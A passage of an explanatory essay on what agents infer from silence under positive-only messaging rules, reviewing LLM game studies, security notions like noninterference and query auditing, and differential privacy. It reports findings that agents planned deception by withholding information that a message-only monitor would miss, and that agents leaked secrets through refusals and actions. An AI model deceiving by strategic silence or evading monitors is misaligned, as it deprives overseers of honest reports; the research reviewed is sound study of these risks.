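Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, measured more directly what models infer from omissions. In their game, MixTalk, a sender has 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, each with a value from 0 to 4. The sender can state any number of the values, truthfully or not, and adds a short justification. The receiver can check a few of the claims and must then estimate every value, including those the sender left out.

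Five models played every role against one another. For each receiver, Mahmud and colleagues calculated a score that they call pessimism:

pessimism = Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − eᵢ), summed over the facts the sender left out

Here μᵢ is the average value of fact i before the receiver hears anything, eᵢ is the receiver's estimate, and wᵢ is its weight in the receiver's score. The weights add up to 1. Suppose a used car's service record averages 2 and has a weight of 0.1. If the seller doesn't mention it and the buyer guesses 1, the guess adds 0.1 to the buyer's pessimism. If the buyer ignores the omission and guesses 2, the guess adds nothing.

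With 12 facts, the five models scored between 0.03 and 0.10. With 24 facts, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00, Kimi K2 scored −0.01 and GPT-4.1 mini scored −0.02.

The score depends partly on how much the senders left out. With 12 facts, senders left out only about 28% on average, weighted by each fact's importance to the sender, so a low score could mean that the receiver had little to be pessimistic about. With 24 facts, senders left out about 59%, and these three receivers still estimated the missing values at almost exactly the average.

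That looks like the fully naive receiver in the laboratory experiments, but the game gave receivers several reasons not to be suspicious:

- Senders lost points for every claim they made, so a sender might leave out a good value because stating it cost more than it was worth.
- Senders did not always want a high estimate. For some facts they did best when the receiver guessed the true value, so an omission there was no sign of bad news.
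- The instructions told receivers to use the average for a missing value if they had no relevant information. A model that didn't count the omission as information would do exactly that.
- The instructions told senders to give plausible reasons for what they left out, such as privacy or a document that hadn't arrived.

Mahmud and colleagues also do not report the true values of the omitted facts, whereas Jin and colleagues had those values for their own game. Without them, a pessimism score near zero could reflect either a mistake or a reasonable interpretation of silence in a game that penalizes speaking.

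With 12 facts, the two models that left out the most were also the least persuasive senders. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini left out about half of the facts by weight and had average scores of 0.43 and 0.47, while the other three models left out between 8% and 17% and scored between 0.51 and 0.53. Omission may not be the cause, because Gemini also wrote by far the least convincing justifications, and GPT-4.1 mini was the only model that never overstated a value.

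Mahmud and colleagues ran another comparison that comes closer to a positive-only channel. They paired a sender, Grok 4.1 Fast, with a receiver, GPT-5 mini, and varied how far the receiver could trust the sender's messages. In one version, the receiver saw the true value of anything the sender disclosed. The sender then largely stopped fabricating information and revealed mainly favourable facts, so it adopted something like a positive-only rule without any ban on negative messages. In another version, the receiver couldn't check anything, and the sender could make any claim without penalty.

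Milgrom's argument implies that the receiver should be most suspicious of omissions when claims are verifiable. GPT-5 mini instead became more pessimistic as claims became less credible. Its pessimism seems to reflect general distrust of the sender more than an inference from the omission. However, it is partly justified by the difference in cost, because a sender has less reason to leave anything out when claims are free.

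### Noticing without acting

A receiver that understands what an omission means may still fail to act on it. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, using a game in which a model builds structures from coloured blocks. The instructions sometimes leave out a colour or a number, as in "stack two blocks". The natural assumption is that the new stack should match the last one.

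The game has two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Pia leaves out a detail only when this assumption fills it in correctly. Lisa also leaves out details that the assumption fills in incorrectly. The model sees the intended structure after each attempt, so it can learn whose omissions it can safely fill in.

GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all filled in Pia's missing details correctly in 89% to 98% of cases. They reported less confidence after Lisa's incomplete instructions than after Pia's, so they had learned something about how much they could infer from what each speaker left out.

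In a second version, the models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question deducted 5. The natural assumption was right for 4 of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions, so guessing lost an average of 3.3 points, while asking and then building correctly earned 5. With Pia, guessing earned 10 points and asking earned 5. A builder should therefore have asked Lisa about every missing detail and Pia about none.

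Bila and colleagues report that some models asked too many questions regardless of who was speaking, while others guessed when they should have asked. The models rated Lisa as less reliable but did not use this when deciding whether to ask.

A missing colour is simpler for B than a missing recommendation, because Lisa isn't trying to hide anything. But B could show the same gap between estimate and action when it deals with suppliers. It might report a 33% risk for a supplier A hasn't recommended, then place the order as if the risk were 20%. An experiment would then find a leak if it measured B's stated estimate, but not if it measured only B's purchases.

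Models that bargain with each other show a similar gap. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer and a seller negotiated over cheap goods such as rice. In some rounds, only one of them knew both sides' price limits. An AI judge rated how far the uninformed agent trusted the other's claims, on a scale where 2 meant it weighed them critically and 3 meant it tended to trust them. Five models' average scores ranged from 2.25 to 2.69. The judge also found that the informed agents were usually misleading.

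Yet the uninformed agents got the better deals, because they opened with tougher offers and the informed agents conceded more. Their written responses to the other side's claims therefore poorly predicted how they would bargain. The ratings measure trust in what an agent said, and an agent that tends to believe claims may be less trusting when it hears nothing.

### Senders that plan to stay silent

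Some agents use silence deliberately. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated world where they gathered resources and could talk freely. The researchers did not mention deception or strategy in the prompts, and they compared the agents' private plans with the messages the agents then sent.

In 61% to 93% of the rounds in which an agent had planned to deceive, it did so by withholding information and sent no deceptive message. Withholding mattered most among agents with competing goals, whose deception was planned about four times as often as it was impulsive. Among agents with fully shared goals, that ratio was roughly reversed.

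A monitor that reads only messages would have missed most of this planned deception. An agent may also keep bad news to itself without a ban, in which case restricting it to positive messages would change little about what it sends. The 61% to 93% figure covers only the senders' behavior, not how other agents interpreted the missing messages.

Planning to withhold information is easier than judging how much one has already revealed. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) tested that judgement in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* with a party game called The Chameleon. Four players see a list of 16 words. Three know which word is secret, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then all four vote on who the chameleon is. If the chameleon is caught, it can still win by guessing the secret word.

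The three informed players need clues clear enough for them to recognise one another but too vague for the chameleon to guess the secret. If they instead gave uninformative clues and all voted for the first player, they would catch the chameleon a quarter of the time. It would then guess wrong in 15 cases out of 16, so they would win about 23% of games.

The models did much worse than that. Against a GPT-5 chameleon, informed players running on six different models won between 0% and 6% of games. Informed players running on GPT-5 caught the chameleon in 64% of games but lost all of those games, because the chameleon always guessed the secret. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, the chameleon could find the secret from the first informed player's clue about 85% of the time, compared with 6% for a random guess.

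Telling the informed players to be cryptic helped only a little. When Llama 3.1 played every role, a captured chameleon guessed the secret 86% of the time. The instruction lowered this to 68%, and altering the informed players' internal activations to make them more secretive lowered it to 48%. For Qwen3 the figures were 71%, 68% and 56%. Karabag and colleagues suggest that the models aim for a moderate clue but underestimate how much another player can infer from it.

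The game requires players to speak and rewards them for showing that they know the secret, so some leakage is part of the task. An agent under a positive-only rule, however, can stay silent, so the results apply more to weak praise than to silence. They suggest that a model choosing a harmless-sounding phrase for a mediocre supplier may inadvertently reveal the supplier's grade. A filter for unfavourable words would not stop this, since none of the clues in the game had to be unfavourable.

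### A direct test

None of these studies restricts one model to positive messages and measures what another model concludes from its silence. MixTalk comes closest to measuring the receiver's conclusions, but its senders could state low values. In the simulated company, the agents had to hide one secret but could raise other complaints instead.

The supplier example could be turned into such a test quite cheaply. To begin with, the sender, A, should be a simple script and not a model, so that the experimenter knows the speaking rate. The receiver, B, is a model that knows 20 suppliers in 100 are bad. It reads A's rule, sees which suppliers A has recommended, and gives its estimate of the risk for one that A hasn't. It then decides whether to buy. The formulas from the first section give the correct estimate under each rule:

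| What B knows about A | Correct estimate after silence |
|---|---|
| A was offline and could not send anything | 20% |
| A recommends half of the sound suppliers and may not criticise | 33% |
| A recommends 90% of the sound suppliers and may not criticise | 71% |
| A recommends every sound supplier and may not criticise | 100% |
| A recommends half of the sound suppliers and reports 90% of the bad ones | 5% |

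Comparing B's estimate with the one it gives when A is offline would show how much of the correct adjustment B makes. People in the five-number game made about 60% of it. Unlike MixTalk's, the instructions should not tell B what to do about missing messages. In some runs, B should see only A's past recommendations and have to work out the rule from them, because real agents will often have to do the same.

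The test would not need many runs. If B's estimates vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 20 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a full shift in B's estimate from 20% to 33%. Detecting a shift half that size would take about 80 runs per condition.

A second stage would replace the script with a model that writes its own messages but is forbidden to say anything unfavourable. The experimenter would run each conversation twice, once with a particular supplier sound and once with it bad, keeping everything else the same. Any consistent difference in B's estimate for that supplier is a leak, whether it comes from silence, weak praise or a cue nobody anticipated. The experimenter would then repeat the test, showing B only which suppliers A has recommended, to measure how much of the leak comes from A's phrasing.

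A should also predict B's estimate for each supplier it doesn't recommend, as Jin and colleagues asked their human senders to do. If models predict that B's estimate will stay near 20% when it actually rises to 33%, they are failing to account for what B infers from their silence, and telling them to be discreet is unlikely to help much.

The experimenter should run the second stage with the same model in both roles and again with different models, because two copies of one model might settle on the same favourable phrase for a mediocre supplier without having agreed on it. Some pairs should trade for many rounds, with B learning after each purchase whether the supplier was sound, since such feedback nearly removed the error in people. In some of those runs, the ban should begin halfway through, when B has already learned to take A's silence as reassurance. The number of bad suppliers B buys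 from before it stops taking silence as reassurance would measure how long the ban keeps working.

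## Security and privacy results: building a channel whose silence reveals little

An experiment like this measures what one model infers from silence, but another model may infer more. Computer-security researchers therefore look for channels that reveal nothing however well the receiver reasons. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced their standard definition, which calls one group of users "noninterfering" with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

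This can be tested by deleting the first group's commands from the full list given to a computer system and running the rest again. The system passes if every member of the second group sees exactly what they saw before. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that doesn't exist at first. If the commands for creating and changing it are noninterfering with some user, the system must always tell that user that the file doesn't exist, whatever other people have done to it. The system would fail the test if it showed "access denied" only after someone had created the file.

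For agents A and B, the equivalent test is to change one supplier from sound to bad, leave everything else alone, and compare what B sees. Silence counts as something B sees. If A acts partly at random, the probabilities have to match:

P(message | sound) = P(message | bad), for every possible message and for silence

Any informative positive-only rule fails this test because, as the first section showed, silence can leave B's estimate unchanged only if praise does too.

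Noninterference is therefore useful only when the secret is different from the fact B needs. Suppose B needs to know whether a supplier can deliver by Friday, and the secret is whether the supplier is close to bankruptcy. Then A can report on Friday deliveries for every supplier, in the same format, without looking at any supplier's finances.

Even then, B may be able to infer the secret from what A is allowed to report, a problem that Goguen and Meseguer explicitly leave aside. Suppose 20% of suppliers are close to bankruptcy, and half of these can deliver by Friday, compared with 90% of the others. A supplier that can't deliver then has a 56% chance of being close to bankruptcy. The paper *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* deals with the same problem in databases, where leaving sensitive entries out of an answer doesn't protect them if the remaining entries depend on them.

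### Refusals that reveal the answer

Some databases answer questions about groups but must not reveal anything about individuals. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* describes an auditor that checks whether an answer, combined with all earlier answers, would reveal something private. If so, the auditor refuses to give it.

Suppose a database records how many faulty deliveries each of three suppliers has made. B may ask about the three together but must not learn any single supplier's number. B asks for the total and gets 12. B then asks for the largest of the three numbers.

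If the largest is 4, all three must be 4, so the auditor refuses to answer. If it is more than 4, B can't tell which supplier has which number, so the auditor answers. But B knows how the auditor decides, so B can infer from a refusal that each supplier made exactly four faulty deliveries, which is what the auditor was trying to hide.

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed that the auditor should decide without looking at the data. It may use only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which B already has. The auditor considers every set of numbers that adds up to 12. Since the answer would be unsafe for one of them (4, 4 and 4), it refuses to answer, whatever the real numbers are. B could have predicted the refusal, so B learns nothing from it. The later journal version is titled *Denials leak information* (2014).

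This protection makes the auditor refuse in many cases where an answer would be harmless. Three whole numbers can add up to 12 in 91 ways, and the auditor refuses in all 91 cases to protect one. A positive-only rule avoids these extra refusals by letting A look first and then decide whether to speak, which is why A's silence is informative.

### Neither confirm nor deny

Public bodies in Britain normally have to say whether they hold requested information, but sometimes they may "neither confirm nor deny" holding it. According to *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, guidance from the ICO, the country's information regulator, the aim is to "leave entirely open the position" so that nobody can infer anything from the reply.

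The reply "neither confirm nor deny" works only if public bodies also give it when the true answer is harmless. Suppose the police have files on 5 of 100 people, and each person asks whether they have one. If the police say "no" to the 95 without files and "neither confirm nor deny" to the other 5, those 5 know that they have files. If the police say "no" to only 90% of the 95, a person who gets the evasive reply still has a 34% chance of having a file. Because "no" is good news here, the police would be following a positive-only rule, and the silence formula gives the same 34% for a speaking rate of 0.9.

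A tribunal quoted by the ICO made the same point in 2012, saying that if authorities couldn't use the reply when they held nothing, "there would be little point in it". The Jersey Office of the Information Commissioner's *When to refuse to confirm or deny* tells authorities to use the reply for every request for a certain type of information, whether or not they hold it. The ICO also lets an authority choose the reply by considering what a yes or a no would reveal in theory, so the authority can decide from the question alone, like Kenthapadi and colleagues' auditor.

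Authorities sometimes reveal information through the way they refuse a request. In a case decided by a tribunal in 2021, a man had asked the Department for Work and Pensions about surveillance he said it had carried out on him. The department confirmed that it held information but refused to release it. The tribunal said that this confirmation had disclosed something about him. In a 2025 case described by the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, an NHS trust in Bolton confirmed that it held several reviews of its management but would neither confirm nor deny holding one by the accountants PwC. Anyone comparing the replies could guess why that review was different. The tribunal rejected the regulator's view that the trust could reply this way.

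A "neither confirm nor deny" reply, used consistently, also hides things the public may have good reason to know. For Privacy International's *A Freedom of Information Case Study* (2018), campaigners asked public bodies about devices used for mobile phone surveillance. All of the bodies said they could neither confirm nor deny holding the information.

Language models can leak protected information through the refusal itself. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 trials in which a model had a protected value in its context and received an adversarial request. The value appeared in 52 of the final answers, 27 of which were refusals that quoted it. *TUPLE-Bench* (2026) tests for a less obvious leak, in which a model chooses the label "withhold" but the scores it gives to the other labels still show which one it is hiding. Having a simple program send a fixed refusal is safer than having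 the model write one.

When people refuse only sensitive questions, a model can also infer information from the refusal. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated users who talked to a support agent over 80 sessions. In one condition, a filter stopped the users from stating or confirming personal facts such as their citizenship. When the agent brought up health insurance, uninsured users declined to discuss it 14 percentage points more often than insured users. After a refusal, the agent's guesses shifted towards "uninsured", becoming correct more often for uninsured users and less often for insured users.

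This is direct evidence that language models can treat a refusal as bad news, although these refusals followed a remark by the agent and were not plain silence. Kaneko and colleagues had the most success when they instructed the agent not to state personal facts, assume them or ask the user to confirm them unless the user had raised them. If the agent doesn't raise a subject, users have nothing to refuse. In a test with users who could speak freely, the instruction reduced the leak to about the level of an agent without memory and left the agent's helpfulness unchanged.

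### Deadlines and late messages

Goren and Moses state as a rule that B can be sure what A's silence means only if messages arrive within a known time. Suppose A must send a recommendation at time t for every sound supplier, and delivery takes at most Δ. If B has received no recommendation for a supplier by t + Δ, it knows that the supplier is bad.

Goren and Moses say that an agent knows a fact only if the fact is true in every history that looks the same to that agent. If a recommendation could still be on its way, the agent cannot rule out that the supplier is sound and the message is slow. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* explains that in systems with no time limits, agents therefore depend on chains of messages that someone actually sent.

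But B can become suspicious long before it knows anything for certain. Suppose A recommends every sound supplier, and each recommendation still in transit has a 10% chance of arriving on any given day. After d days without a message,

P(bad | silence) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9^d)

This is 22% after one day, 34% after a week and 86% after a month. Uncertain delivery only postpones the leak, unless some recommendations never arrive. In that case, the limit on the speaking rate from persuasion theory applies to the share that eventually arrive.

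Publishing all recommendations together on a fixed date has the opposite effect. B can no longer learn anything from the order in which A praised suppliers, but after that date B knows that a supplier without a recommendation was left out, not just delayed.

### Five designs for the supplier channel

The designer of the supplier channel could use any of these methods, or combine them. As before, 20 of 100 suppliers are bad, and B knows the rule and reasons correctly.

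**A fixed reply.** A says "no comment" about every supplier.

Before inspecting anything, A picks 50 of the suppliers at random and announces that it will never discuss them. It recommends every sound supplier among the other 50.

Agent A randomly sorts suppliers into groups of ten and praises each group that has at least eight sound members.

**Uncertain timing.** A recommends every sound supplier, with the random delays described above.

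A randomises its replies, recommending 75% of sound suppliers (60 of 80) and 25% of bad ones (5 of 20). It is silent about the other 20 sound suppliers and 15 bad ones.

| Design | Risk after silence | Risk after praise | What B learns per supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must-praise rule, for comparison | 100% | 0% | 0.72 bits |
| Fixed reply | 20% | No praise | 0 bits |
| Half closed in advance | 20% if closed, 100% if open | 0% | 0.36 bits |
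| Praise for groups | 35% | 13% | 0.05 bits |
| Uncertain timing, after 7 days | 34% | 0% | 0.18 bits |
| Uncertain timing, after 30 days | 86% | 0% | 0.58 bits |
| Randomised replies | 43% | 8% | 0.12 bits |

Only the fixed reply leaks nothing, and it gives B no help in finding sound suppliers.

Closing half the suppliers has the same effect as letting B see from A's travel records which half A inspected. In both cases, B learns nothing about 50 suppliers and identifies 10 bad ones with certainty. Closing cases suits a designer who knows beforehand which ones are sensitive. A has to close them before it inspects, because closing a case after finding something wrong would warn B.

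Group praise reveals the least of the designs that reveal anything, but it is crude. If B won't accept a risk above 30%, it buys from the praised groups, which contain about 59 sound suppliers and 9 bad ones, and avoids about 21 sound suppliers in worse groups. The groups must also stay fixed. If B swaps one member of a praised group for another supplier and A falls silent, the number of bad suppliers in the group must have risen from two to three, so B knows that the supplier it removed is sound and the new one is bad.

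Randomised replies require A to recommend some bad suppliers. B can correct for this on average, but it can't tell which 5 of the 65 recommendations are false.

### What randomised replies guarantee

A can produce these rates by flipping a coin for each supplier. If it lands tails, A recommends the supplier only if it is sound. If it lands heads, A flips again and recommends the supplier if that flip is also heads, whatever the inspection found. The statistician Stanley Warner introduced this kind of method in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions, so that a respondent's "yes" could always be due to chance.

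The method satisfies a privacy standard called differential privacy. In the standard's simplest form, a method is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. Here A is silent about a bad supplier with probability 3/4 and about a sound one with probability 1/4, a ratio of 3. For praise the probabilities are reversed, so the ratio is again 3. So ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Ligett (2016), in *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response*, presents this calculation from the standard textbook, Dwork and Roth's *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014).

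By Bayes' rule, A's message or silence can multiply B's odds that a supplier is bad by at most 3. B's odds start at 1 to 4, or 20%, and silence raises them to 3 to 4, or 43%. The factor is the same whatever B's prior, so silence would raise a 50% prior to 75%. In persuasion theory, by contrast, the limit on the speaking rate depended on B's prior and on the risk B would accept.

A truthful rule can limit the effect of silence just as well. If A recommends two thirds of sound suppliers and no bad ones, silence also multiplies the odds that a supplier is bad by 3. A then recommends 53 sound suppliers, while the randomised rule recommends 60 sound ones and 5 bad ones. The truthful rule isn't differentially private, because a recommendation proves that the supplier is sound. But a designer who wants to hide only bad news can accept that, and may prefer losing seven correct recommendations to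 making five false ones.

Ligett gives the general rule that the ε values of separate reports add, so the factors multiply. Two independent silences multiply B's odds by 9 and raise its estimate to 69%, and three raise it to 87%. As with a may-praise rule, A can prevent this by deciding only once for each supplier. But if three suppliers share a factory and are either all sound or all bad, silence about all three can still multiply the odds by 27, even if A decides only once for each.

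Deniability can sound more protective than it is. *Connecting Randomized Response, Post-Randomization, Differential Privacy and t-Closeness via Deniability and Permutation* (2018) measures it by how uncertain the receiver remains after an answer. Under the 75% rule, silence raises B's uncertainty about a supplier from 0.72 to 0.99 bits. The supplier can plausibly deny being bad, but B's estimate of the risk has more than doubled.

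### Choices made by AI agents

Agents can leak a secret by choosing carefully among harmless messages. *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must send a case to a company's HR department without revealing that the employee depends on a visa. Deleting the word "visa" doesn't hide this if the message still mentions a renewal deadline and a sponsor. In the paper's tests, messages of this kind raised an attacker's accuracy in guessing the secret by 74 percentage points.

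Xu and colleagues then built a selector that knew the secret and picked the least revealing adequate message for each case, sometimes a bare receipt and sometimes a vague reason. Its choices still raised the attacker's accuracy by 23 points because they depended on the secret. When the researchers masked the words and made all messages the same length, the messages' form alone still raised accuracy by 21 points. An agent that checks its draft only for names would miss this leak.

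Their solution applies noninterference to the form of the message. The receiver's request and the published policy determine the format, and the sender fills in only the facts that the policy allows. If the sender can't meet the request, it sends a fixed refusal, and the decision to refuse may not depend on the secret either. They prove that the messages then reveal nothing beyond the permitted facts. In their tests, the attackers gained no detectable advantage and the receivers always got what they needed. Cruder methods were much less useful. In one set of tasks, sending only a receipt failed to meet 68% of the receivers' needs, and using one fixed level of vagueness failed to meet 39%.

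The attackers were small language models, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the tests. But the proof doesn't cover cases where a permitted fact reveals the secret. For example, if A may say which suppliers it recommends, and the secret is which ones are bad, even a perfectly uniform format doesn't help.

An agent's actions can leak as much as its messages. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that browse the web for a user. The user told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website. The agent then learned a private fact on one site, such as the user's trade union, and went to a second site for a different task. There it could pick an option linked to that union or a general option that worked equally well.

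Agents picked the option that matched their secret in 61% of 7,630 sessions. When they held a different secret, they picked that same option only 1% of the time, so a general preference for it can't explain the result. In 18% of sessions, the agent had written in its notes that it must not share the information, but it still gave the secret away in 57% of those sessions. If A bought supplies only from firms it had found sound, and B could see the orders, B would learn the same thing without any recommendation.

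The agents recorded the secret in their notes in 93% of sessions when the first task required it, compared with 26% when they could do the task without it. Once the secret was in the notes, they leaked it more than 80% of the time, whether or not the first task had required it. Shahriar and colleagues therefore suggest limiting what an agent carries from one task to the next, since a secret the agent has forgotten can't influence its later choices.

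For this reason, *MNC* counts tool calls, logs and stored memories as possible leaks, along with messages. It measures how much better an attacker can guess the secret from all of these than from the public result alone, and takes the highest figure across a set of attackers.

Erasing a negotiation doesn't hide whether it succeeded. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, study "NDAI zones", in which an inventor's agent and an investor's agent negotiate inside protected hardware. If they don't reach a deal, the system erases the conversation and releases nothing. The inventor's idea stays private, but both sides know that there was no deal. If good inventions usually lead to deals, the lack of one is evidence that this invention isn't good.

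### When the receiver needs the bad news

Sometimes the negative information is a safety warning. If the 20 bad suppliers sell brake parts that fail, B should find out quickly and with certainty, and silence is a poor way to warn B.

Suppose A can't send messages a tenth of the time. Even under a must-praise rule, B then hears nothing about 28 suppliers, 8 of which are sound, and can't tell a dangerous supplier from a broken connection. If A may also send warnings, B receives 72 recommendations and 18 warnings. The remaining 10 suppliers have the usual 20% risk, and B knows to ask about them again.

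When a channel carries only warnings, silence can mean either that all is well or that the sender has crashed. Goren and Moses describe systems in which every part stays silent unless it detects a problem, so the other parts can infer that all is well without receiving a message. For serious hazards, it is better to require a message whether or not a part detects a problem.

A designer may still have good reasons to keep criticism out of the main channel, such as stopping false accusations from spreading quickly. Agent A can then report problems separately to someone who can investigate them, such as a safety office. The office must keep the reports confidential, but its response may reveal who made them.

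*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) studies an auditor who receives confidential reports about several organisations and chooses which one to audit next. If an audit soon follows a report, and only three employees knew about the problem, the organisation can guess who reported it. Richter and Kusner therefore require that a single report change the probability of any set of possible audit sequences by at most δ. Watching the audits can then add at most δ/2 to someone's chance of guessing correctly whether a particular report exists.

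They show that randomised response works badly here. With ten organisations and a δ of 0.1, an auditor who chooses completely at random misses the most-reported organisation 90% of the time. One who sometimes follows the reports and otherwise chooses at random must still miss it at least 80% of the time to keep the guarantee. Richter and Kusner do better by adding random noise to a running count of reports and auditing the organisation with the highest total. One report then makes little difference, but many reports about the same organisation stand out from the noise.

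This works poorly for an urgent danger that only one agent has seen, because with δ at 0.1, a single report can raise the chance of an audit by at most 10 percentage points. In an emergency, the office has to act on one report, even if others can then work out who sent it.

The sender also has to trust the route enough to use it. Bottazzi and Park tested this with ten models that played an inventor's agent answering a buyer's questions. A judge scored how much each reply revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the agent was told the conversation had no hardware protection and 0.45 when it was told it did. A successful security check raised the average only to 0.47, and a failed one cut it to 0.09. The models differed widely. After a successful check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed much more and GPT-4o much less. Selling an invention is different from reporting a hazard, but a designer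 shouldn't assume that an agent will speak openly just because a route is secure.

A working channel for reporting problems can also make silence in the main channel as reassuring as it was before the ban. If A reports 90% of the bad suppliers to the safety office, which removes them from B's list, and still recommends half of the sound ones to B, the chance that a supplier still on the list is bad when A says nothing to B about it falls from 33% back to 5%.
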